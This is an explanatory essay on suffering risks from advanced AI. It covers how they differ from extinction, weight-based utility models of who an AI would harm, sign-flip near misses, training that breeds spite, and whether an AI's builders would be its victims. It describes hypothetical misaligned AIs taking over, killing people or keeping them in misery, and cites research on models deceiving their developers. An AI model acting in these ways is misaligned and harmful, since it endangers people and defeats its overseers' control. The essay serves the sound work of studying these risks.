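# Suffering risks from advanced AI: how they differ from extinction risk, and whether the builders would be the victims

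## What a suffering risk is and how it differs from extinction

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. Writers on the long-term future distinguish it from extinction risk, the risk that all humans die, and think advanced AI could cause either. The literature on s-risks is small. Brian Tomasik more or less coined the term in a 2013 essay, and much of the work since has come from two groups, the Center on Long-Term Risk (formerly the Foundational Research Institute) and the Center for Reducing Suffering. Many of their members believe that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness.

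A narrower claim is that if a powerful AI system caused suffering, on purpose or by neglect, its builders would be more exposed to it than other people. Builders here means the researchers, engineers, executives and overseers who make and train the system. No single author has worked this claim out in full, and how one judges it depends partly on what one counts as a suffering risk.

### An AI that kills and an AI that keeps people alive

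Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gives an early example of how AI could cause extinction. Someone asks a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

The machine in this story is a misaligned AI, meaning its goals differ from the ones its builders intended. Theorists often describe an agent's goals with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible state of the world. The agent tries to make that number as high as possible. Here a world with the problem solved gets a high number, and human lives do not affect the number. Solving the problem is the machine's terminal goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Gathering matter and building computers are instrumental goals, which it pursues only as a means to that end, and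 the deaths are a side effect of pursuing them.

Now suppose that the same machine had some use for living people, say as subjects in experiments on human reasoning, and that its utility function gave no weight to how they felt. It would keep them alive for as long as the experiments went on, in whatever condition suited the experiments. The machine is no more malicious than in the first story, but the harm to humans continues instead of stopping when the last of them dies.

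Extinction does not rule out suffering, though. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), point out that futures without humans could differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. An AI that had killed everyone might build worker robots, or supercomputers that simulate the early Earth for scientific purposes. Some of these might contain digital minds, which are minds that run on a computer. Philosophers have not settled whether a digital mind can suffer, and much of the literature on s-risks depends on the answer.

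### Bostrom's grid and the column past death

In the same 2002 paper, Bostrom sorted risks by scope (how many people a disaster would affect) and intensity (how badly it would affect each of them), with probability as a third dimension. Scope could be personal, local or global, and intensity could be endurable or terminal, which makes six categories. At the personal level, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal car crash is terminal. At the local level, a recession in one country is endurable and a genocide is terminal. At the global level, the thinning of the ozone layer is endurable. Bostrom called risks that are both global and terminal existential risks, meaning those that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential.

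*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises this typology for not counting mass suffering without extinction as existential. The criticism is partly right, since Bostrom classes a Nazi-style empire that lasted for a decade as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover. But his "terminal" category includes fates other than death, such as a lifetime prison sentence for one person or permanent enslavement for a people, so endless worldwide misery would count as existential. The 2002 typology has no category for outcomes worse than terminal ones.

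Bostrom later made room for suffering risks in his classification. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he extended the scope axis to cover all future generations and renamed the worst ordinary severity "crushing". He also added two labels in brackets, "cosmic" for scope and "hellish" for severity. He explained in a note that, on some theories of value, there are states much worse than death, but he did not develop the point.

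Two works of 2017 took it up. Max Daniel, in the talk that became the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), placed s-risks at the far corner of the enlarged map, with the largest possible scope and the largest possible severity. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, drew a smaller grid with a third column:

| | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
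|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | Death | Long torture, then death |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Extinction | Hellish conditions for everyone |

The personal box in the last column is easy to defend. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom rated certain conditions, such as dependence on a feeding tube, as worse than death. Such answers are predictions, and they may well be too pessimistic. Sotala and Gloor also mention a study of slum-dwellers in Calcutta who reported more satisfaction with their lives than an outsider would expect. The survey shows that people expect some lives to be worse than death, but it is weaker evidence about how those lives feel to the people living them.

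### How much suffering counts

There are at least three ways to set the threshold for a whole civilisation. The most common is to compare future suffering with past suffering. Sotala and Gloor speak of "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", vastly more than Earth has seen so far, and Daniel uses nearly the same words. Suffering on this scale is more plausible than it sounds if digital minds are possible, because Sotala and Gloor quote a published estimate that a single star could support 10^25 of them. If even a small fraction of such a population lived in misery, their total suffering would far exceed all the suffering in human and animal history.

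Althaus and Gloor instead require the suffering to be significant relative to expected future suffering, which is the probability-weighted average over all possible futures, counting only suffering that somebody could affect. Suppose the expected future holds a million times as much suffering as Earth's past. An event that added a thousand times the suffering of Earth's past would easily meet the historical definition, but it would raise the expected total by only 0.1 per cent, which is hard to call significant. The relative definition suits people deciding where to put their effort, but the historical one is easier to apply when describing an outcome because nobody knows the expected total.

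A third approach is to judge outcomes by whether suffering outweighs happiness. Sotala and Gloor use a deliberately crude scoring system in which a mostly happy life counts as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1, and never existing as 0. From this they get three grades of outcome.

- In an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of the population at some time suffers so much that the total overwhelms all the suffering in Earth's history, however happy everyone else may be.
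- In a net suffering outcome, there are at some time more people with predominantly unhappy lives than with predominantly happy ones.
- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the unhappy lives outnumber the happy ones even when one adds up everybody who will ever live. Things never get better, or never by enough.

An outcome can fall under one grade without falling under the others. A world of four happy people and six miserable ones scores 4 − 6 = −2, so it is a net suffering outcome, but not an astronomical one. If a hundred happy people follow them, the running total rises to 98 and the outcome is no longer pan-generational. The score also leaves out intensity, since a life of mild gloom and a life of torment both count as −1.

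Althaus and Gloor give an example that shows how an s-risk can differ from an existential risk. A future contains 10^35 happy individuals, and some event adds 10^25 unhappy ones. That is more than a quadrillion unhappy beings for every person now alive, so the event is an s-risk by any of the usual definitions. But the future still has ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one and has kept nearly all of its potential. The event is therefore an existential risk only in the weak sense that the future would have been even better if the 10^25 had been happy too.

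Writers disagree about how to classify such cases. Daniel introduced s-risks as a subclass of existential risk, as do Grey and Segerie (2025) in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. But Daniel acknowledged that an s-risk could fall outside existential risk. If a quarter of the universe were full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness, someone who thought the happiness outweighed the suffering might regard humanity's potential as fulfilled. Althaus and Gloor instead treat the two as overlapping categories, which seems better. Quiet extinction is only an existential risk, the 10^25 case is only a suffering risk, and a future of endless misery under a misaligned AI is both.

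### Incidental, agential and natural suffering risks

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts the possibilities by how the suffering would come about.

An incidental s-risk arises when an efficient way of reaching some goal happens to cause a great deal of suffering. For example, an AI might run huge numbers of simulations of human minds to understand psychology better, and the simulated people might be able to suffer. The agent responsible is either indifferent to the suffering or, as with factory farming, would prefer to avoid it but is unwilling to use a less efficient method.

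In an agential s-risk, someone intends to cause harm. Baumann gives sadism, hatred of an outgroup and revenge as motives. An example would be a dictator who controlled advanced technology and punished rule-breakers far more harshly than deterrence required, if there were enough victims.

Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. Wild animals on Earth endure hunger, disease and predation, and if such life were common on many planets, the total suffering would be astronomical. If humans carried wildlife to other planets, Baumann would count the resulting suffering as incidental, because a human project would have caused it. He thinks natural s-risks are the least worrying of his categories because astronomers have found no sign of alien life and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering to appear.

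An s-risk can be agential rather than incidental even if the AI does not value suffering for its own sake. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (DiGiovanni, 2023) includes among agential s-risks those in which an AI deliberately causes suffering as a means to another goal, for example as a tactic in a conflict with another AI. Daniel treated conflict as a separate class, alongside accident and evil intent, and judged evil intent to be only a tiny part of the problem.

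Who the victims would be depends on the type of suffering. Incidental suffering falls on anyone or anything useful to the system or in its way, while agential suffering falls on those an agent picks out. Anyone who argues that builders are especially exposed therefore has to show that they would be unusually useful to a system or that it would have some reason to single them out.

### Whether extinction is the worse outcome

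Nearly every moral view counts both outcomes as bad. They disagree about which is worse, largely because they disagree about how much it matters that extinction would prevent happy lives, and about how many happy lives would make up for a miserable one.

Classical utilitarianism adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, weighing them equally. As Sotala and Gloor explain, a utilitarian may consider a future of 10^20 happy humans exactly as good as a future of 10^20 miserable ones is bad. If the happy future is worth +10^20, extinction 0 and the miserable future −10^20, then the miserable future is twice as far below the happy one as extinction is. A utilitarian should therefore worry equally about extinction and the miserable future if extinction is twice as probable. The same arithmetic makes utilitarians tolerant of suffering within a large and mostly happy future. They would rather avoid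 an astronomical or even a net suffering outcome, but might accept one if it allowed more happiness elsewhere or later. They would reject a pan-generational suffering outcome in all circumstances.

Suffering-focused views give suffering more weight than happiness. Althaus and Gloor express this weight as a normative exchange rate, the amount of happiness a person thinks can counterbalance a given amount of suffering. If a future contains happiness H and suffering S, and the exchange rate is r, the future's value is H − rS, and it is better than an empty universe only if H/S is greater than r. In the example of the 10^25 unhappy beings, counting each being as one unit, H/S is ten billion. In Daniel's universe, three quarters happy and one quarter miserable, it is 3. A person with an exchange rate of 1 judges both futures better than an empty universe, while a person with a rate of 100 judges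 only the first better. Some philosophers hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the most extreme suffering. For them r has no finite value, and neither future is better than an empty universe.

Much therefore depends on a number that no experiment can determine. Althaus and Gloor, who prioritize reducing suffering, urge people who share their values to cooperate with those working to prevent extinction rather than oppose them, partly because other people's values deserve respect and partly because both sides gain from compromise.

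Some views avoid the exchange rate. One is the Asymmetry, which holds that creating a miserable life is bad, while creating a happy one is at best neutral. Someone who holds this view can still want everyone now alive to survive, but doesn't count the vast happy populations of the distant future in the comparison. Under theories of rights, s-risks are wrong for other reasons, for example because a mind trapped in torment has lost any meaningful autonomy.

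One argument for prioritizing extinction prevention doesn't depend on any view about happiness. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that, since people are unsure which moral view is right, they should above all keep humanity alive to go on thinking about it. DiGiovanni replies that survival is not enough, because futures with s-risks also tend to be ones in which ordinary human values no longer guide what happens, and an AI that had permanently disempowered its makers would leave them no chance to act on better conclusions. This reply is strong for futures under a misaligned AI, but weaker for those in which humans keep control and tolerate some suffering at the margins, because they could still change their minds.

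This comparison treats the outcomes as equally probable, which they may well not be. DiGiovanni himself thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction.

### Measures that help with both risks, or with one

People disagree about how to rank the two risks, so Sotala and Gloor suggest looking for measures that reduce one without raising the other, or that reduce both. Efforts to prevent an AI arms race are a plausible example, since a race tempts developers to skimp on safety and makes conflict between rival systems more likely. Althaus and Gloor make a similar point about global stability, which plausibly improves both the chance that humanity survives and the quality of the future if it does.

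Some measures reduce only one of the two risks. Daniel gave the toy example of a superintelligent AI that was certain to shut down after 1,000 years. The shutdown would hardly reduce the risk of extinction, since the AI could kill everyone in its first week, but it would end any suffering that would otherwise have continued. Disaster shelters instead reduce the risk of extinction. They help some people survive a catastrophe but, in Daniel's view, leave the later course of history roughly as it would have been.

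Even shelters that helped humanity survive a catastrophe would slightly raise the probability of an s-risk in a human future, which is the probability that humanity survives multiplied by the probability of an s-risk given survival. To take invented numbers, if shelters raised the probability of survival from 80 to 90 per cent and the probability of an s-risk given survival stayed at 1 per cent, the overall probability of an s-risk would rise from 0.8 to 0.9 per cent. Althaus and Gloor suspect that the increase would be larger, because a civilisation that had to rebuild might end up with harsher values and fiercer arms races. The shelters could still be well worth having on a utilitarian view, but perhaps not on a strongly suffering-focused one.

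Research on alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their builders intend, is the hardest case to classify. Sotala and Gloor expect it to reduce s-risks along with extinction risk, since hardly anybody wants a future full of suffering. DiGiovanni is more doubtful because it could backfire in several ways. Better control over AI would also help a malevolent ruler. A system with ordinary human values might spread sentient life through space with little regard for its welfare. And a near miss, an AI that has learned most of human values but gets an important part wrong, could be more dangerous than one that has learned none of them. He concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be robustly good for reducing s-risks, but he doesn't conclude that it does harm.

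### A few thousand victims

If an AI took its builders captive and kept them in misery for the rest of their lives, this would not be an s-risk by the usual definitions, though each of them would suffer a worse-than-death outcome, a fate that a person would rather die than undergo. Baumann does not count even factory farming, with its tens of billions of animals a year, because an s-risk has to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude. Daniel began his talk with a television story in which an operator speeds up time for the digital copy of a woman, so that she goes through months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Daniel said that this was not an s-risk either. An s-risk would require suffering many orders of magnitude greater, for instance the same ordeal in a very large population of such copies.

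As a rough illustration, five thousand builders held in misery for fifty years would suffer for a total of 250,000 person-years. The eight billion people now alive together live that many person-years in about a quarter of an hour. If only one in a thousand of them were comparably miserable, their suffering would match the builders' total in less than twelve days. More intense suffering among the builders would narrow the gap between the two totals but not close it.

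Keeping people alive for longer or copying them digitally could close that gap. Five thousand people kept alive for a billion years would add up to five trillion person-years. A trillion digital copies of each of them, running for one year, would add up to a thousand times as many, more than the Earth's present population would live in 600,000 years. Both routes assume technology that does not exist, and the second also assumes that digital minds can suffer.

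A net suffering outcome, in Sotala and Gloor's sense, could occur with only a few thousand people suffering. If an AI killed everyone else and kept only its builders alive, in misery, unhappy people would outnumber happy ones. This would also be an existential catastrophe, but the amount of suffering would fall far short of astronomical.

The literature on s-risks is therefore an imperfect guide to what would happen to builders. It deals mainly with enormous numbers of animals and artificial minds. Althaus and Gloor think this is one reason the subject gets so little attention, since everyone has a selfish motive to prevent extinction, whereas s-risks seem remote and their likely victims strange. If builders would be among the victims, they would have a selfish motive to prevent s-risks too. The claim about builders also requires much less moral theory. A builder who compares her own death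 with surviving in misery does not need to weigh suffering against the happiness of future populations, and her comparison is the same whether she has five thousand fellow victims or 10^25.

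## How an AI's goals determine who suffers

What a powerful AI would do to people depends on whether people figure in its utility function, and how. The literature has no standard formula for this, but a simplified one covers most of the scenarios that writers on s-risks discuss:

U(w) = g(w) + Σ aᵢ · hᵢ(w)

Here w is a possible future and U(w) is the number the AI assigns to it. The term g(w) covers everything except people, such as the number of factories or finished calculations. For each person i, hᵢ(w) is that person's condition as the AI measures it, and aᵢ is the weight the AI gives that condition. The symbol Σ means adding up the products aᵢhᵢ(w) for everyone the AI counts as a person. We set hᵢ to 0 when the person is dead, so positive values are conditions the AI rates above death and negative values are conditions it rates below.

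### Zero, positive and negative weights

Suppose an AI must choose whether one person is dead, living well, or living in misery. The numbers here are invented. Keeping her well uses resources worth 3 units of g, keeping her in misery uses 1, and her death uses none. An accurate measure rates death at 0, living well at +10 and misery at −10. A crude measure that registers only survival rates death at 0 and both living conditions at +10. The AI chooses the condition with the highest total, which is its rating minus the units of g used.

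| Weight | Measure | Dead | Living well | Living in misery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either | 0 | −3 | −1 | Death |
| +1 | Accurate | 0 | 7 | −11 | A good life |
| +1 | Crude | 0 | 7 | 9 | Misery |
| −1 | Accurate | 0 | −13 | 9 | Misery |
| −1 | Crude | 0 | −13 | −11 | Death |

If every person's weight is zero, everyone dies except those who are more useful alive, because any way of keeping people alive uses resources. For example, if experiments on one person added 4 units to g, keeping her in misery would score 3 and keeping her well would score only 1, so she would live in misery.

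Equal positive weights on an accurate measure give everyone a good life if the weights are large enough. In this example the weight has to exceed 0.3, because 0.3 × 10 equals the 3 that the AI gives up by keeping her alive. Below that the AI lets her die, even if her weight is positive.

With the crude measure, everyone survives but suffers, because the AI saves 2 units per person by withdrawing comforts that the measure does not count. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives a more general result. It models a world with limited resources in which the AI's reward depends on only some of the attributes people care about. Under certain conditions, an AI that optimises any fixed, incomplete reward eventually leaves people arbitrarily worse off, whatever state the world starts in. Roughly, it keeps taking resources from the attributes outside its reward to raise those inside it. The theorem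 does not show that people would suffer, since being much worse off could mean being dead. Suffering becomes more likely than death when the reward covers survival but not comfort. The paper also shows that people can gain from such an AI if some of the theorem's assumptions do not hold.

An AI could also give positive weight to the welfare of a few named people and zero weight to everyone else's. Everyone else would then die unless they were useful to the AI. The few would be the only people with good lives if the AI measured welfare accurately, but a crude measure would make them the only ones who suffer. Whether the builders would be the victims depends partly on whether an AI's goals could single them out like this.

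An AI with a negative weight is an enemy, but the last two rows of the table show that it does not always cause suffering. If the AI's measure is crude, it kills the person, because death is the lowest condition it can distinguish. It keeps her alive in misery only if its measure includes conditions worse than death.

### Indifference and slight caring

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that an AI whose goals gave no weight to what happens to anyone would leave no survivors. It could burn living things for energy. Even if it ignored them, it would want the sun's energy, and the Earth would freeze once the AI had surrounded the sun with collectors. People who had built one superintelligence could also build another, and killing them would probably be easier than guarding against a second one.

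He also thinks trade would not protect people for long. Humans keep cows partly because they cannot yet turn a cow's matter into something more useful. The number of horses fell sharply after cars arrived, and many of those that remain are alive because people like them. Similarly, an AI that could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner would do so, unless it liked people.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that Soares had not asked how much an AI would gain by killing everyone. He guessed that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Sparing people would mainly delay the AI, perhaps by a month, because it would have to keep the Earth habitable while industry expanded. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide whether people survived. Christiano estimated that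 a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and human societies spend more than that on many things they hardly care about, including respect for gods they doubt exist. He thought it hard to be confident that an AI with messy preferences would not care about humans at all.

In terms of the formula, Christiano argued that the weight people need to survive is close to zero. Soares answered that his post was only about a completely indifferent AI. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something rather like humans, but he expected such an AI to build an improved imitation of them instead of leaving the originals alone. The two largely agree about what a weight of exactly zero would mean but disagree about the effect of a very small weight, which depends on what the AI is measuring.

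Christiano's reply is therefore more reassuring about extinction than about suffering. An AI with a small positive weight would keep people alive using as few resources as its measure allowed. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, points out that such an AI might boil the oceans and house the survivors in a shelter. It might also scan people's brains and run them as software, which could take about a trillionth of its resources.

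A reader's comment on the same notes gives a worked example. Suppose an AI loses 1 unit of utility for each living human it kills, gains 10 from a star that it hands over to humans, and gains 1,000 from a star that it uses itself. It would lose eight billion units by killing eight billion people, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing them. But it would never hand a star over to humans, because it would lose 990 units each time. The commenter thought that training that had otherwise failed was very unlikely to produce such clean preferences.

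Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky list stranger possibilities in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that cared about people getting what they want might grant every wish, including spiteful and vengeful ones. It might put digitised people into a simulated world and leave them there, and the first to master the environment would become a permanent dictator. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes. Soares and Yudkowsky offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and only some of them involve severe suffering. An AI that cared slightly about people would cause misery on a large scale only if its measure rewarded survival and largely left out pain. That is possible, but human writing contains so many complaints about pain that a measure learned from it would probably take some account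 of pain.

### Mind crime and suffering subroutines

An AI with no interest in people could still find it useful to simulate minds. Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for suffering that takes place inside an AI's own computations. Baumann gives the example of an AI that simulates human minds to study psychology, which would be mind crime if the simulations were detailed enough to be conscious. There could be far more victims than living people, because an AI that was unsure what someone was like might simulate many versions of that person. Sotala and Gloor add that an AI might simulate the history of life on Earth to estimate its chances of meeting other civilisations. That could repeat hundreds of millions of years of wild animal suffering.

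An AI may not need to simulate complete people to predict human behavior efficiently. It could work with probabilities over human traits, much as weather forecasters work without tracking every molecule in the atmosphere. But a partial model of a person might also be conscious, and nobody knows how much detail consciousness requires.

Suffering subroutines are parts of an AI system, or subordinate agents it has built, that can suffer. Pain evolved in animals because it guides behaviour, and Sotala and Gloor suggest that it might be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligence that needed worker robots might therefore build them to feel pain. It would have no evolved empathy to stop it, and if it had no equals, it might have no strategic reason to acquire any.

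Such workers might also have little happiness to offset the pain. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative emotions prompt specific responses, as fear prompts escape, while positive ones encourage open-ended activities such as play, which build skills and friendships over time. An AI that wanted obedient specialists would have more use for negative emotions. This argument rests on several conjectures, and an engineer who can design minds from scratch may be able to use error signals that nobody feels. The scale of the problem also depends on how simple a system can be and still suffer. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, an AI would be much less likely to create suffering by accident.

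In the formula, these minds would usually fall under g because the AI does not count them as people. Giving every human being an accurate, positive weight would not protect these minds. Even an AI that counted them might accept their suffering. Sotala and Gloor give the example of a strictly utilitarian AI that accepts Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in colonising space loses 10^14 potential lives. If painless robots took an hour longer to design, 3.6 × 10^17 potential lives would be lost, and the AI might well build the robots that suffer.

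The victims in all these cases are mainly digital minds. A living person would be involved only if the AI copied that person specifically, and a generic human model would be enough for most scientific purposes.

### The pit around the peak

We can picture the possible AI designs as a landscape in which height represents how good the resulting future would be. Most of it is a flat plain of AIs whose goals have nothing to do with people and which kill everyone fairly quickly. A tall, narrow peak represents AIs that share human values. A pit, possibly much deeper than the peak is high, surrounds the peak and represents AIs that almost share those values. If the pit exists, alignment research could backfire in one of the ways DiGiovanni fears.

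Brian Tomasik gives two examples of such near misses on his website, Reducing Suffering. In SignFlip, an AI is instructed to maximise V, a perfect representation of human values. A cosmic ray then strikes the computer and changes V to −V, so the AI brings about whatever humans would most hate. In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong and the creatures have severe mental illnesses. Tomasik expects the second case to produce far less suffering for the same resources, because the AI is not trying to cause it.

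Sotala and Gloor describe another kind, in which an AI gives too much weight to values that people once held. Some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams. An AI that learned its values from the whole historical record could make similar judgements on a much larger scale.

The usual argument that small errors in an AI's values are disastrous implies a future with hardly any minds, rather than one full of suffering. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs it, a slightly wrong utility function may agree well with the true one in familiar situations, but a powerful optimiser searches a much larger space of possible futures, where the two diverge. The future it chooses is then no better by human standards than one picked at random. A random arrangement of matter contains hardly any minds, happy or unhappy. To produce a future full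 of suffering, an AI's values would have to be right about which minds should exist but wrong about the condition they should be in. Carlsmith also notes that, as stated, the argument would apply to small differences between two people's values, which suggests that it may prove too much.

Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that anyone would get so close to the right values and still miss. They imagine an AI that has every human value except a liking for novelty, and so repeats the same perfect day forever. They argue that engineers skilled enough to get that close could almost certainly stop the AI from acting before the work was finished. This is a good reply to near misses that come from incomplete work, but a weaker one to slips, which skilled people also make. Tomasik gives the example of an IT worker on Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign who meant to call a suspicious email "illegitimate"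 but typed "legitimate". Hackers then got into the campaign chairman's account, whereas a reply of pure gibberish would have done no harm.

To be dangerous, a sign flip must also leave the AI competent. A commenter in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* imagines a future language model that has learned to write programs. Reversing its reward would make it produce useless code, which would be mostly harmless. Researchers made a sign error of this kind in 2019 while training GPT-2, an early language model, and it did not make the system dangerous. If the error is present throughout training, the system never acquires the skills it would need to do harm. But if an AI plans well and ranks its plans with a separate utility function, reversing that function would leave its planning intact, so the error could still be dangerous.

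Tomasik uses a rough calculation to show why even an improbable sign flip might matter. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering. Giving an AI a concern for suffering can then prevent at most that millionth, while a sign flip would produce the maximum. If the probability of a flip is above one in a million, giving the AI this concern does more harm than good on average. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on its conclusion.

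He is also unsure whether near misses are worse overall than wide ones. Near misses would be rare without alignment research and impossible if the research succeeded completely, so the risk of one must be highest somewhere in between, and further research could raise or lower it. But an AI that had learned most human values might at least avoid the worst forms of agony, while an indifferent one would run its simulations without regard for any suffering in them.

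### Designing an AI that cannot find the pit

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, proposes designing AI systems so that no small error could turn them into something worse than an AI that kills everyone. He first considers adding a decoy term W to the utility function V, so that U = V + W. Under W, the worst possible event is a certain meaningless string of characters appearing on a piece of paper. If the sign of U flips, the AI fills the universe with such pieces of paper instead of the things people dread.

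Yudkowsky thinks this would fail. An AI that could modify itself would notice that people would produce such paper only because W penalized it, so it would delete W from its successors. The designers might instead choose a harmless event that sometimes happens anyway, which would give the AI a reason to keep W. They would then have to make W small enough that the AI did not spend all its effort on preventing the event.

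He prefers to leave the information out. An early AI would have no complete account of human values. It would carry out limited tasks and avoid any side effects its operators had not approved. If people labelled examples for it, they would give the same label to death and to anything worse.

In the earlier example, this amounts to a measure that rates death at 0, a good life at +10 and misery at 0. With a weight of +1, the AI still chooses a good life, which scores 7, over death at 0 and misery at −1. If the weight flips to −1, a good life scores −13, death 0 and misery −1, so the person dies instead of suffering an outcome worse than death. The change has no downside as long as the system works, unless a good life is out of reach. In that case, the AI would have no reason to prefer death to misery except that misery takes more resources.

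Yudkowsky does not think designers can keep an AI far from causing extinction in the same way, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is also close to one that could destroy it. Outcomes worse than death seem to him much smaller targets, and therefore easier to avoid. The proposal also reduces the leverage of anyone who wants to threaten the AI, since the AI does not distinguish such outcomes.

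The proposal is hard to follow in current practice because developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, which describes in detail what people fear more than death. The system contains this information whether or not its goals refer to it. Developers can still try to keep it out of whatever part of the system ranks outcomes, if they can find such a part.

### How training might produce spite

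A sign flip gives an AI negative weights by accident, but training might also produce them directly. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines spite as a terminal preference for frustrating other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. Its target may be everyone, members of some group or those who have wronged the agent. They note that humans rarely want to seriously harm others unconditionally, but that the desire to punish wrongdoers is found everywhere. Hostility to outsiders is also widespread and has played a large part in genocides.

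They describe four ways spite could arise. One is that it might be useful as a commitment. Other agents will give in sooner to an opponent willing to bear heavy losses to hurt them, so training that rewards success in bargaining could favour spiteful agents.

Competition could have the same effect without bargaining. Suppose one agent scores 10 and its rival scores 12, and the training process keeps only the winner. The first agent can win by gaining 3 points or by making its rival lose 3. If the second method works often enough, the agent may come to value its rivals' losses for their own sake. An AI trained on many zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, would be under this pressure.

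An AI might also copy spite from people. Humans often retaliate even when they gain nothing from it, and negotiators tend to overestimate how much their interests conflict with the other side's. A system that learns from human behaviour could infer that people value harming their opponents.

Finally, a useful habit might generalise badly. Human vengefulness probably evolved as a deterrent, yet people take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence. Macé and colleagues give a parallel from machine learning, where a group of agents could learn to cooperate because each would punish any betrayal for ever. Because no agent betrays another, the punishment would never happen during training, so nothing would correct its severity.

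The first two routes require training against other agents, and a system that learned to dislike rival players would not necessarily dislike people. Copying from humans could affect any system trained on human data, but the same data include many condemnations of cruelty. Macé and colleagues suggest some easy precautions, such as selecting agents by their own scores instead of their rank and filtering out spiteful examples. They are not confident that these would work in an AI whose alignment had otherwise failed, because nobody can yet predict how tendencies formed early in training affect a system's final goals.

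### Whether a weaker AI would cause more suffering

According to an argument from March 2026, among misaligned AIs strong enough to defeat humanity, the weaker ones would cause more suffering. People usually assume that a more capable misaligned AI is more dangerous.

Part of the reason is that a very capable AI might take over within hours, and most people would die before they understood what was happening. A weaker one would have to fight a long war with cruder methods. Greenblatt's notes partly support this, since he also expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people during a takeover.

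The author puts more emphasis on what happens to people who survive. Humans farm animals because they cannot yet make meat and leather as cheaply any other way, and they breed dogs into painful shapes because they have no better way to get what they want from a dog. An AI that could not build its own workers or experimental subjects would use people in the same way. A more capable AI would make substitutes and have no reason to keep anyone alive. This is Soares's point about cows and horses seen from the victim's side, since the suffering in his examples ends when the animals are gone. The danger would be greatest in a middle range, where an AI can overpower people but still needs them. The author concludes that delaying an alignment failure has value even if the failure is certain, because a later system would probably be more capable when it failed.

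The mechanism is plausible for an AI that is indifferent to people and only wants their services. It does not help if the AI has goals about particular living people, whether kind or cruel, because a substitute would not satisfy those goals. When a reader raised AIs that want people to suffer, the author replied that their strength would make little difference, because a weak one would eventually become strong. The same reasoning can be used against the main argument, because an indifferent AI that improves quickly will need people only briefly, which will also limit the suffering.

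Substitutes may also be able to suffer. A highly capable AI could create far more digital minds than there are people, so greater capability might spare humans while increasing total suffering. The argument therefore applies, at best, to people alive at the time of the takeover. That group is relevant to the claim about builders but is not the most important one for s-risks.

The author's main objection to their own argument concerns warning shots, failures visible and limited enough for people to learn from. A weak misaligned AI might rebel and lose, and the shock could lead governments and companies to prevent any later attempt. The author replies that the argument covers only cases in which the AI wins, and that its practical value depends on how well people would use a warning. The reply is logically sound, but it removes much of the support for the practical conclusion, because someone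 deciding whether to delay must also consider the cases in which the AI loses.

Delay could also change how likely alignment is to fail. According to Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, systems with more powerful hidden reasoning are more likely to strategically deceive their developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weaker AI has a 10 per cent chance of taking over and would then cause 10 units of suffering, while a stronger one has a 40 per cent chance and would cause 3. The expected suffering is 1 unit for the weaker AI and 1.2 for the stronger. Building the stronger AI would therefore be worse, even though it would cause less suffering if it took over, and it would also be far more likely to kill everyone.

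### How well a utility function describes current systems

A utility function can be part of an agent's machinery, or it can be an outsider's summary of the agent's choices. SignFlip requires the first kind, because the cosmic ray must have a stored function to reverse. Today's language models have no such stored function. Training adjusts billions of numbers to make some outputs more likely than others, and none of those numbers is the weight given to a particular person. Soares himself, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, expects the first artificial minds to be a mess with no clearly separate goal. He thinks their eventual aims will depend on how they resolve their internal conflicts.

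The formula works better as a summary of choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) elicited language models' preferences and computed utilities from them. It found that the preferences were coherent, and interprets this as evidence that the models have value systems of their own and are not just repeating biases in their training data. It also examined exchange rates between the things the models value. When those things are people's lives, the exchange rates correspond to ratios of the weights aᵢ. But these are stated preferences, and a model's choices between hypothetical outcomes may not predict what it would do with real power.

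The problem of the badly measured h can arise even in an AI that has no stored utility function. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates it to the principal–agent problem, in which one party sets incentives for another whose actions it can only partly observe. If an employer pays for what it can measure, employees may neglect everything else, even though nobody has written a utility function into them. A sign flip is a much less natural error in an AI without a stored utility function, because reversing many learned habits would be more likely to produce confused behavior than consistent opposition to what people want.

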